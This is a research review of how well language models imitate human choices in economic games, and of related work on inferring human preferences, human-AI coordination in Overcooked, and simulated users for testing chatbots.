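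Cooperation varied more with the developer than with a model's size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time, and its two smaller ones about 39 per cent. Cooperation rates for Google's models rose over successive generations, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso describes this as a decline across generations, though size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. A researcher who upgraded from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would have turned a fairly cooperative simulated population into a mostly selfish one without changing the prompt.

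The models did not all face the same opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The nine larger ones played only fixed strategies, once for each combination. How often a player cooperates depends on its opponents, so this design may explain some of the differences between models. It probably does not explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, because that model cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after its opponent had just cooperated. *BehaviorBench* (2026) points out that most studies have language models play one another, and that few use records of human play as the opponent.

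Last-round cooperation also fell outside the human range of 10 to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Embrey and colleagues' practised players also cooperated until late in the game, but stopped in different rounds.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction. Reciprocity alone could produce a similar rate of cooperation in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. If it kept to these rates, and about 60 per cent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate about 57 per cent of the time in round ten.

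### One model is not a crowd

Copies of one model vary less than a group of people. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4o in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* and found that simulated groups were more cooperative and more uniform than human ones. Raising the temperature is the easiest way to vary the answers, but it does not necessarily produce the variety found among people.

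Teo's study of level-k players tested this with 360 combinations of settings for Qwen 2.5, an older family of models that researchers can run on their own computers. The settings were six model sizes, five temperatures, three ways of framing the game, two levels of numerical compression, and the presence or absence of instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests.

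In a four-player public goods game, higher temperatures spread out the models' contributions, but only around a single most common choice. Teo argues that people's choices vary because different people reason differently, whereas temperature only adds noise to one way of reasoning. No combination of model size and temperature reproduced the human distribution of contributions. Teo measured the largest gap between the models' and humans' cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The gap averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 for each model size.

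The result was more extreme in the beauty contest, where the largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. This is the highest number left after two rounds of ruling out guesses that make no sense, whereas people's guesses cluster near 33 and 22.

Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, out of 20, while the models' contributions rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round on average, depending on model size. Contributions fell in a few combinations, but not as fast as people's did.

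Yet the largest model's response to a single round was close to a person's. When Teo told it the other players' average contribution, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, depending on the temperature. The range for people who match others' contributions is 0.5 to 0.7. Fischbacher and Gächter attributed the decline in people's contributions to this incomplete matching, so a model can respond to others as people do without showing the decline that usually results.

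Teo concludes that a language model retrieves a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game and does not update it during play. The largest tuned version of Qwen contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it usually did not contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it. This conclusion does not hold for all models. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o gradually cooperated less when grouped with o1, and Gemini 3 Pro clearly reacted to the last round.

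Some models adapt less well than people. Zheng and colleagues had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against two predictable programs. One usually repeated a winning move and, after losing, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. People and models both beat this program on average. The other usually repeated a losing move and, after winning, switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this program on average, while the models finished 6.4 wins behind over 50 rounds.

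Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, found that as people gained experience in three games, they shifted fairly steadily from tempting moves to ones that were stronger in the long term. In a small version of Othello, for example, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible, even when this leaves them with worse moves later. Language agents designed to learn from their own past games often improved only briefly, so they would be poor models of practised players even if their first games looked human.

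### Choosing at random

In some games, a player has to be unpredictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether language models can be. The tests, run in November 2026, used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three models that researchers can run themselves (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5). The models played a one-shot version of asymmetric matching pennies in which the row player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each action half the time, however large one of the prizes becomes.

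When the prize was largest and the models reasoned first, all six chose the action that could win it in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People chose it 96 per cent of the time in the experiment that Foster adapted. By this average, the models were excellent substitutes for people.

The game with equal prizes shows why the average can mislead. All six models almost always picked whichever action the prompt listed first, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. They still chose each action about half the time overall, as the equilibrium requires, but only because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts.

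Foster then removed the opponent and told the models what probability to give each option. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely option every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. People tend to match the probabilities instead, as most of those who played Liu and Halpern's poacher did.

Showing the models their earlier choices created a different pattern. When both options had a probability of one half, Gemma 4 made 48 sequences of ten choices, and every sequence contained exactly five of each option. A fair coin would split evenly in only about a quarter of such sequences.

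A random-number tool largely fixed the problem when Foster specified the probabilities, reducing the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, however, the models could choose whether to use the tool, and Gemini used it in only 38 per cent of decisions when the prize was largest. Foster also read a sample of replies given without the tool, and in many the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action.

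Some researchers, including Coletta and colleagues, estimate probabilities by repeating a prompt. This is a problem if the model always picks its preferred action, because it would give the same answer every time even if its reasoning included the right probabilities.

### Why the answers differ from people's

The training text probably includes textbook solutions in addition to descriptions of the original experiments. For the beauty contest, it may therefore contain both the equilibrium guess, 0, and the average human guess, 37. Which guess influences the model's answer may depend on whether the model treats the prompt as a problem to solve or as a request to imitate a person. Memorised solutions cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-5's judgements were closer to perfect play than people's even for unfamiliar board games.

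Instruction tuning may explain some of the generosity. Among Teo's Qwen models, the tuned versions made larger first contributions than the untuned ones, and tuning affected the first contribution more than any other setting. Tuning could also explain the differences between developers' models in Affonso's results, but developers also use different training text, and the study cannot separate these causes.

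Reinforcement learning may push in the opposite direction. Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Even if this training includes no games, it could teach a model to look for the single correct answer, and the model may then treat a prisoner's dilemma as an exercise whose answer is to defect. A researcher who chose imitation to avoid maximising a reward would then reintroduce some of that maximisation through the demonstrations.

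The large drops in cooperation from GPT-4o to o1 and from Gemini Flash to its reasoning version are consistent with this explanation. But Claude 3.7's small drop suggests the effect is not inevitable, and GPT-4o became less cooperative just from reasoning in steps. The models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of training the same model with and without rewards for correct answers and comparing both versions with people.

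### Do models compute only the rational answer?

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo offers a single explanation for the gap between models and people. It describes a decision y in a well-known game as

y(person) = y(strategic) + δ

y(language model) = y(strategic)

Here y(strategic) is the standard theoretical solution, and δ is how people depart from it because their ability to compute it is limited. Teo argues that a language model can retrieve the solution from its training text and so avoid the limits that produce δ. In unfamiliar games, the model may depart from the solution in its own ways.

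The cooperation data do not fit this claim well. The standard solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but Teo's table of evidence includes a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. GPT-4o gave away half its money when giving nothing would have earned it the most. A single solution also cannot explain why GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. The claim fits GPT-5 Nano, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 better, since they mostly defected.

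Teo allows the baseline to be level-k reasoning or quantal response where the Nash equilibrium is an implausible description of behaviour. But if a researcher can choose the baseline after seeing the answers, the claim becomes very hard to disprove. For people, the equation is true by definition, because δ is defined as the difference between their choices and the baseline.

Teo proposes more useful tests for telling human departures from rational play apart from those of language models, including whether a departure persists when the game is reworded. Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test, in which they described a one-round prisoner's dilemma either as having a single round or as having a zero chance of continuing after each round. People cooperated 10 per cent of the time under the first description and 9 per cent under the second. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose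 from 37.5 per cent to 100 per cent.

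## Can behavioural theory or human data make language models better stand-ins?

Researchers bring a language model closer to human play mainly by changing the prompt or by training the model further on records of what people chose. With enough human data from one game, either method can usually match how people play it. Predicting how people will play a game is harder when no human data exists for it.

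### How a prompt can fit too well

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, use an invented example to explain the difficulty. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give another, who has no say. Suppose eight people, each with $20, give $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. A prompt telling a language model to pick random numbers between 6 and 9 would reproduce these gifts very well, and a prompt describing the player as self-interested but fair might do so too.

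Giving the player only $5 would show which prompt is better. The random-number prompt would require gifts larger than the whole sum, while a self-interested but fair player could still give $1 or $2. Holding back some of the answers would not reveal this difference. If a researcher chose the prompts using four of these people and tested them on the other four, both prompts would pass, because all eight played by the same rules.

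Testing a prompt against data from new people playing under the same rules shows whether the researcher has fitted the quirks of one sample. The researcher can only learn whether anything in the prompt carries over to another situation by testing it under new rules.

### Ten prompts for one game

Manning and Horton, who both worked on the earlier paper on simulated economic agents, tried their method on the 11–20 money request game, in which asking for exactly one less than the other player earns a bonus of 20. In Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's original experiment, published in 2012, 108 students played for shekels; 62 per cent asked for 17 or 18, and 12 per cent for 19. GPT-4o with no extra instructions asked for 19 in 87 per cent of 1,000 attempts.

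Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described a player who reasons a certain number of steps ahead. GPT-4o answered 100 times under each prompt. The researchers then looked for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the students' choices, by minimising

d(P, Σ_θ w_θ P_θ)

Here P is the distribution of human choices, P_θ is the distribution of GPT-4o's answers under prompt θ, and w_θ is the share of simulated players who receive that prompt. The function d measures the distance between two distributions. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

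A prompt for a player who varies between one and three steps received 47 per cent of the weight, and one for a player who varies between zero and five steps received 34 per cent. A prompt describing "Homo Economicus", the textbook money-maximiser, received none. The weighted prompts produce a population of different simulated players rather than many copies of one. This population's choices had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.3 from the students' choices, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4o without the prompts.

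That improvement proves little because the researchers chose the weights to produce it, so they kept the same weights and tested them on two variants from the 2012 study. In the first, every request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels, plus the bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. In the second, asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The most common human request rose to 19 in both. The mixture had a divergence of 0.15 in the first variant and 0.28 in the second, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for unadapted GPT-4o.

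Prompts with no relevant theory behind them failed this test. Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o the identities of 20 historical figures, and the fitting procedure put 89 per cent of the weight on Julius Caesar. With the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, the procedure put all the weight on one. Neither set fitted even the original game much better than the unadapted model. A third set, of ten prompts that each named a number to pick, matched the original game perfectly but could not respond to a change in the rules. All three sets did worse than unadapted GPT-4o on both variants.

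The 2012 results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the researchers next ran four new games, using the numbers 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, with 955 people recruited online. The mixture reduced the divergence by 53 to 73 per cent compared with the unadapted model. In two of the games, it predicted the new players' choices better than the students' choices in the corresponding 2012 games did.

However, theory and overfitting are not always easy to tell apart. One of the ten prompts describes someone who picks low numbers at random because they believe this is the best way to win. It received 11 per cent of the weight, although it is more like the instruction to pick numbers between 6 and 9 than like level-k theory.

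### A sample from 883,320 games

For a larger test, Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the guaranteed payment, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. Some rules reward players for matching each other, some for undercutting, and some for choosing numbers with an even sum. They drew 1,500 of the 883,320 possible games at random and recruited 4,500 people, each of whom played one game once. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or about three people per game. The simulated players used the weights fitted months earlier to the 108 students.

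The main measure is how much probability a method gave to the action a person actually took. If one method gave it 15 per cent and another 10 per cent, the ratio is 1.5. The table gives the average ratio (a geometric mean) between the mixture of prompts and each alternative:

| Alternative | Probability from the mixture, relative to the alternative |
|---|---|
| Unadapted GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 |
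| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Equal probability for every action | 1.22 |

Dividing the ratios to compare the last row with the others shows that uniform guessing, which gives every action the same probability, beat unadapted GPT-4o by a factor of about 1.26, the cognitive hierarchy by 1.21 and the equilibrium by 1.13. Only the mixture, of the four methods, did better than uniform guessing. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, which favours uniform guessing. Manning and Horton reduced this effect by assuming that players choose at random 20 per cent of the time, except in the cognitive hierarchy, which already includes random players.

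The mixture looks better on a simpler measure. People chose its top prediction 24 per cent of the time and one of its top three 53 per cent of the time. The games had between 6 and 21 possible actions, so random guesses would have been right about 9 and 26 per cent of the time.

The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model is weaker evidence than the others. Manning and Horton registered the other analyses before collecting the human data, but added this one after readers suggested it. They also fixed the cognitive hierarchy model's average number of reasoning steps at 1.5, a value from earlier research, because they had no data from the new games to estimate it. A better value might have narrowed the gap.

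The researchers sampled the games at random, so their estimates apply to all 883,320 games, not only the ones people played. That is an unusually strong result for a simulation of this kind. But in every game two players each choose a number once, so the estimates do not extend to repeated games, bargaining or games with messages. All the simulations used GPT-4o.

Both authors disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations, and Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic. They used a model from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. They also registered the main analyses in advance, which left them less room to choose favourable ones.

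Manning and Horton also used this approach with numerical prompts. For games about dividing money, they told the model how much weight to give its own payoff and how much to dislike receiving less than the other player, then adjusted both numbers to fit human choices. This resembles Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but a reinforcement-learning agent maximises the formula itself, whereas a language model is only given a description of it. Manning and Horton again report substantial improvements with new participants.

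### Is a fuller description better?

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built prompts from the records of individual players. A language model read what someone did in an earlier experiment and scored them from 0 to 10 on traits taken from the research literature, such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others contributed little. It left out any trait the record gave no direct evidence for. Another language model then played a new game using one of these profiles. Each profile listed the evidence beside each score, so even a profile with one trait included part of someone's record.

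The researchers used public goods games, three-person bargaining over chips with private values, and the money request games from Manning and Horton's large experiment. In each case, they found the trait that most improved simulations of one set of experiments, then tested it in simulations of different people playing under different rules. On their scale, a simulation scores 0 if it is as far from the human results as a simple random benchmark, and 100 if it is about as close as another group of people would typically be.

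| Description in the prompt | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One selected trait | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two selected traits | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Full profile | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The general-purpose personas came from existing collections of survey answers and demographic descriptions. Na and colleagues also cite a broader study which found that adding people's demographic details and questionnaire answers did little to improve predictions of individual responses.

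The selected trait in the public goods games was withdrawing after others behave badly, which is close to the imperfect matching that Fischbacher and Gächter blamed for falling contributions. In bargaining it was a tendency to propose large packages of chips, and in the money request games it was sensitivity to payoffs. The single trait was clearly better than the full profile in bargaining, but in the other two kinds of game the differences were too small to separate from chance.

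In the public goods games, describing how readily a player made promises or rewarded others made the simulation less accurate than giving no description, even though both traits are relevant in theory. Traits that helped in the earlier experiments mostly helped under the new rules too.

The money request result has a serious weakness because its score pools the requests from all games with the same bonus rule. If everyone asked for the lowest number in one game and the highest in another, a simulation that got both games backwards would still have a perfect pooled score. When Na and colleagues scored each game separately, the model without a profile did better than the model with one trait or a full profile. The profiles improved the overall mix of requests without improving predictions of how people respond to a particular set of rules. Manning and Horton found an improvement when they scored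 games separately, but they used different prompts and a different measure.

Profiles also transferred poorly between different kinds of game. Public goods simulations scored −68.0 with the payoff-sensitivity trait from the money request games, far below the −1.0 they scored with no profile, perhaps because an agent told that it cares about payoffs keeps its money. Na and colleagues suggest that the trait also transferred poorly because almost every money request player made only one choice, which gives little information about how they generally behave. The public goods trait did, however, improve simulations of the money request games.

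When the researchers changed the language models that wrote and used the profiles, a small set of traits still worked best, but the traits in that set were different. A selected trait is therefore better seen as an instruction that works for a particular model than as a finding about what drives people.

### Training on human choices

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If they are right, more training on human choices might partly reverse this effect.

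The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a description of an experiment, often with a person's earlier choices, and training raises the probability it assigns to the person's actual next choice. This is behavioural cloning, as in chess, except that the network has already been trained on a huge amount of text. Unlike a chess clone, which can only play chess, it can therefore process written rules that appear nowhere in the human records.

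The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a collection of records from psychology experiments that includes tasks on decision-making and memory. Also in 2025, Kolluri and colleagues built the Socrates family of models by fine-tuning on data from social-science studies.

Such a model can make accurate predictions without taking the game's rules into account. If someone has put $10 into the common pot in each of the last five rounds, the model can predict another $10 by continuing the sequence, even if it ignores the multiplier and the number of players. Testing the model on new people under the same rules would not reveal this, because their choices form similar sequences. A better test would keep the earlier choices but change the multiplier or remove the instructions. If the model's predictions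 stay the same where people's choices would change, it has learned to continue sequences rather than to respond to the game.

Reinforcement learning can also use human records by rewarding a model when it predicts a person correctly, but the choice of reward matters. Suppose 70 per cent of people refuse an offer of $2, and the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Always predicting a refusal gives an average reward of 0.7, while predicting a refusal 70 per cent of the time gives only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training would therefore produce a responder who always refuses, which is the most accurate prediction but does not reproduce the variation in people's choices. Rewarding the log-likelihood of those choices, which behavioural cloning maximises, avoids this problem.

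### Matching a population and predicting a person

*BehaviorBench* shows the same tension in existing models. It compares 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. The benchmark was first released in June 2026, and a later revision added models from July. The game records come from MobLab, which employs one of the benchmark's authors.

For the games, the benchmark rescales all choices to a 0–100 range and calculates the Wasserstein distance between the model's choices and people's. This is how far, on average, the model's choices would have to move to match the human distribution. For example, if every person gives 50 and the model always gives 40, the distance is 10. A random resample of the human data would be about 2 away from the original.

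The first two columns below give this distance for first-round choices, one when the model plays the game many times and the other when it directly estimates what share of people would make each choice. The last column gives the average error when the model predicts a particular person's next move from their earlier ones.

| Model | Distance when playing | Distance when describing people | Error on a person's next move |
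|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 16.9 | 32.3 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.4 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 17.7 |

Centaur's answers vary almost as much as people's. Across nine tasks, including the surveys, the standard deviation of its answers was 93 per cent of the human figure, compared with 53 to 70 per cent for the leading general-purpose models. It ranked second of the 20 models at matching populations but 18th at predicting individuals. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model that varies its answers as people do will make more individual errors than one that sticks to a typical answer, as in the example of the $2 offer.

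DeepSeek V3.2 matched Centaur's score in the games without Centaur's specialised training on human choices. Centaur's score is an average over games in which its results differed widely. Its distance was about 5 for both roles in the ultimatum game, but 26 in both the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma.

The general-purpose models were much better at describing people's choices than at matching them in their own play. Gemini 3.1 Pro's distance fell from 21.3 when it played to 5.4 when it described the population. A researcher who needs synthetic demonstrations might therefore do better to ask a general-purpose model for the whole distribution than to collect repeated answers as Coletta and colleagues did. However, these games are famous, so memorised results may have helped. Centaur was much worse at describing people than at playing like them, which suggests that it learned to produce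 individual choices without learning a usable summary of how people behave.

The training objective affected whether Socrates was better at predicting individuals or matching the population. Two 14-billion-parameter versions started from the same Qwen model, but one was trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to rank one answer above another. The fine-tuned version gave no usable answers in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other games, it was closer to the human distribution, with an average distance of 13.1 compared with 22.1 for the preference-trained version. But it was worse at predicting a person's next move, with an average error of 26.8 compared with 19.0.

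The benchmark paper also presents two models, with 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 649,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. Fine-tuning improved both their scores for matching populations, by 46 to 63 per cent, and their scores for predicting individuals, by 4 to 12 per cent.

These gains mostly come from the easier kind of test. The training and test records came from different people, but most of the test questions used games and survey items that the models had trained on. Only the prisoner's dilemma was kept out of training altogether. An average over all the tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would predict play in an unfamiliar game. Centaur and Socrates were trained on other datasets, so the benchmark is probably a harder test for them.

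### Are decision models better than guessing?

The decision models that Saxena and colleagues tested in November 2026 come closer to the spread of human behaviour than language models do, although their developers did not design them to imitate people. TypeSafe, Perplexity, Baseten and Liquid made the four that performed best. The researchers work at University College London and Google DeepMind, and Google provided credits for running its Gemini models. Because the Gemini models did worse than the decision models, the study doesn't appear to favour its authors' own products. A small reservation is that the researchers chose the four leading models by their scores on a general index of decision tasks, and Baseten had reported its own model's score.

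The four models again do less well when compared with uniform guessing. In the economic games, they ranged from 7.2 percentage points further from the human distribution than a uniform guess to 2.4 points closer, measured as a share of the range of possible answers. Every language model, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, was at least 8 points further away than the uniform guess. A uniform guess is hard to beat when human choices are spread almost evenly, as they sometimes are in these games, but it is useless for predicting how people react when the payoffs change.

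Another part of the study addressed that problem more directly, using an earlier field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at varying wages. The share of people choosing a job rose gradually as its relative wage increased. The decision models reproduced this pattern, whereas the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

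Between 25 and 30 per cent of the applicants apparently chose at random without paying attention. The models almost never did, and Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated inattention before comparing the curves. A simulation of the actual applicants would have to include this inattention.

The researchers leave fine-tuning decision models on human choices to future work. They warn that all the human data was published before the models were trained, so the models may have learned from it. They consider it essential to test the models on unpublished experiments with unfamiliar choices.

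## What goes wrong when the model of the person is wrong?

A simulated responder that accepts $2 too often makes the prediction for one game inaccurate, but the same error does more damage when somebody acts on it. Programs use models of people to infer what someone wants, to learn to work with a partner, to train and test chatbots, and to forecast how a market or a population would react to a new rule.

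### Was the refusal a preference or a mistake?

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward they were pursuing, often so that a program can help them get it. This requires an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, with all the person's skill, biases and mistakes included. The program knows only the policy π and has to find a planner and a reward for which

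p(R) = π

Many pairs fit. Here are four for someone who refuses $2 out of $10 in a one-shot ultimatum game:

| What the person wants | How they pursue it | What a helper should do with the next $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Money and fair treatment | Competently | Refuse it |
| Money | In the false belief that they will meet the proposer again | Accept it |
| To lose money | Competently | Refuse it |
| Nothing | By refusing low offers out of habit | Either |

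An earlier section showed that any fixed policy is optimal under some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a converse, that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the observed policy. More observations don't help, since the proof already takes as given what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the program then does to help, its shortfall under some reward consistent with the behaviour is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

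Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and follows the policy mechanically needs hardly anything more, so it is among the shortest.

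Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour cannot even distinguish a goal from its opposite. With an envy weight of 0.5, accepting $2 is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0, so a competent person refuses. A person with the opposite values, for whom accepting is worth 1, also refuses if they always pick the worst option. The program describing this second person is barely longer.

These results hold for any programming language in which such small changes are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They reason that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

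Their remedy is to add "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Even if the responder starts accepting $2 once someone explains that the players will never meet again, calling the earlier refusal a mistake assumes that people choose better when they understand the rules, which observation alone cannot establish.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help identify what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob, either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. She expected to win if she worked out her chances from the cards, but to lose if she went by Bob's confident manner. This inference still requires knowing what each step of her reasoning means.

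### Biased people can be easier to read

Many methods assume that people follow the Boltzmann rule, under which any departure from the best choice is random error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this assumption on simulated people. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time to create eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and a dislike of losses. A program then used up to 30 steps of behaviour to calculate how probable each of 64 possible rewards was.

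When the program knew the person's bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did, at least at some strength. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, whether it is worth $1 more or $3 more, so the program cannot tell from their choices how much better it is. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so the program can estimate the difference from how often they make mistakes.

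In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a program could infer more about a driver's reward when the driver was short-sighted. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so watching them was almost useless. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the program's uncertainty about the reward.

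The advantage disappears when the program assumes the wrong bias. Treating a systematic bias as random error sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. A program that assumes random error infers that they value the nearby reward nearly as much as the larger one.

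Even so, the program often did much better when it was given the right kind of bias, but not its strength, than when it treated the person's errors as random. Chan and colleagues could specify the kind of bias because they had simulated the people. With a real person, someone has to assume which kind applies.

### Advising someone who breaks their plans

Even a program that knows a person's bias exactly may not be able to infer their preferences fully from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) assumes that a program knows exactly how a person discounts the future, knows whether they are naive or sophisticated, and has unlimited data on their behaviour.

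In the main example, joining a gym has a payoff of −1 today, exercising has a payoff of −16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 arrives one step later. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth only −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees that they would not exercise and does not join. Somebody who does not care about fitness would not join either.

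Knowing that the person is sophisticated is not enough to infer what they want from their choices. Suppose someone halves the value of anything a day away, and their choices show that an activity is worth 1 more than staying at home. The activity could be worth −4 today and 10 tomorrow, since −4 + 10/2 = 1, or 6 today and −10 tomorrow, since 6 − 10/2 = 1. An adviser who corrected for the person's impatience by using a daily discount factor of 0.9 would value the activity at 5 in the first case and −3 in the second.

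Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in environments where every episode must end. For any reward, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception in their general result is when the exponential factor equals the person's own discount for the first step. The ambiguity affects advice about what the person should do, but not predictions of what they will do in the same environment.

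Choices in other environments could reduce it. In the example above, a researcher could check whether the person chose the first day's part of the activity when nothing followed. The researcher could also ask people what they would commit to in advance, but using the answer to guide advice assumes that the earlier preference deserves more weight than the later one.

### Working with a partner who makes mistakes

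When a program wrongly expects a person to play well, the person's mistakes usually help it in a competitive game but can hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. When the person chooses badly, the program gets a payoff of 7 instead of the 3 it planned for in the competitive game, and 1 instead of 8 in the cooperative game.

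Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and serve it, and both receive the same reward. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and cloned the human play. They then trained one agent with the clone as its partner and compared it with two agents that had trained only with other agents, one of them by self-play.

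Sixty people each played with one of the agents. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall, leading in three kitchens and roughly matching the better of the other agents in two. The agents trained without human data were rigid. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they played as if everyone would move in a particular direction and kept colliding with people who didn't, until the person gave way.

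The clone imitated people poorly. It sometimes walked into things repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made it move at random when it was stuck. The agent may therefore have benefited from practising with an erratic partner rather than a human-like one. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested that training one agent across many kitchens might also produce habits that suited people.

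Later work supports that suggestion. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens is enough to produce an agent that works well with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also varied the partners, training their agent in constantly changing kitchens with a population of other agents at different stages of learning. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner.

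In a test with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five alternatives in two kitchens it had never seen, and people rated it the most adaptable. It used no human data, so an agent can work well with people without an accurate model of them. But none of the alternatives had trained with a clone of human play, so the result does not show whether human data would have helped further.

Training an agent with varied partners helps only if they include the behaviour of real partners. In one kitchen from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup. Agents that maximise the game's reward therefore cook only onion soup, however many a researcher trains. An agent that had practised with such partners ruined the plans of a person who wanted to cook with tomatoes. The proposed solution is to add training partners with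 a range of preferences, including preferences that lose points.

### Chatbots trained and tested on simulated users

Developers often test customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people, but more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent.

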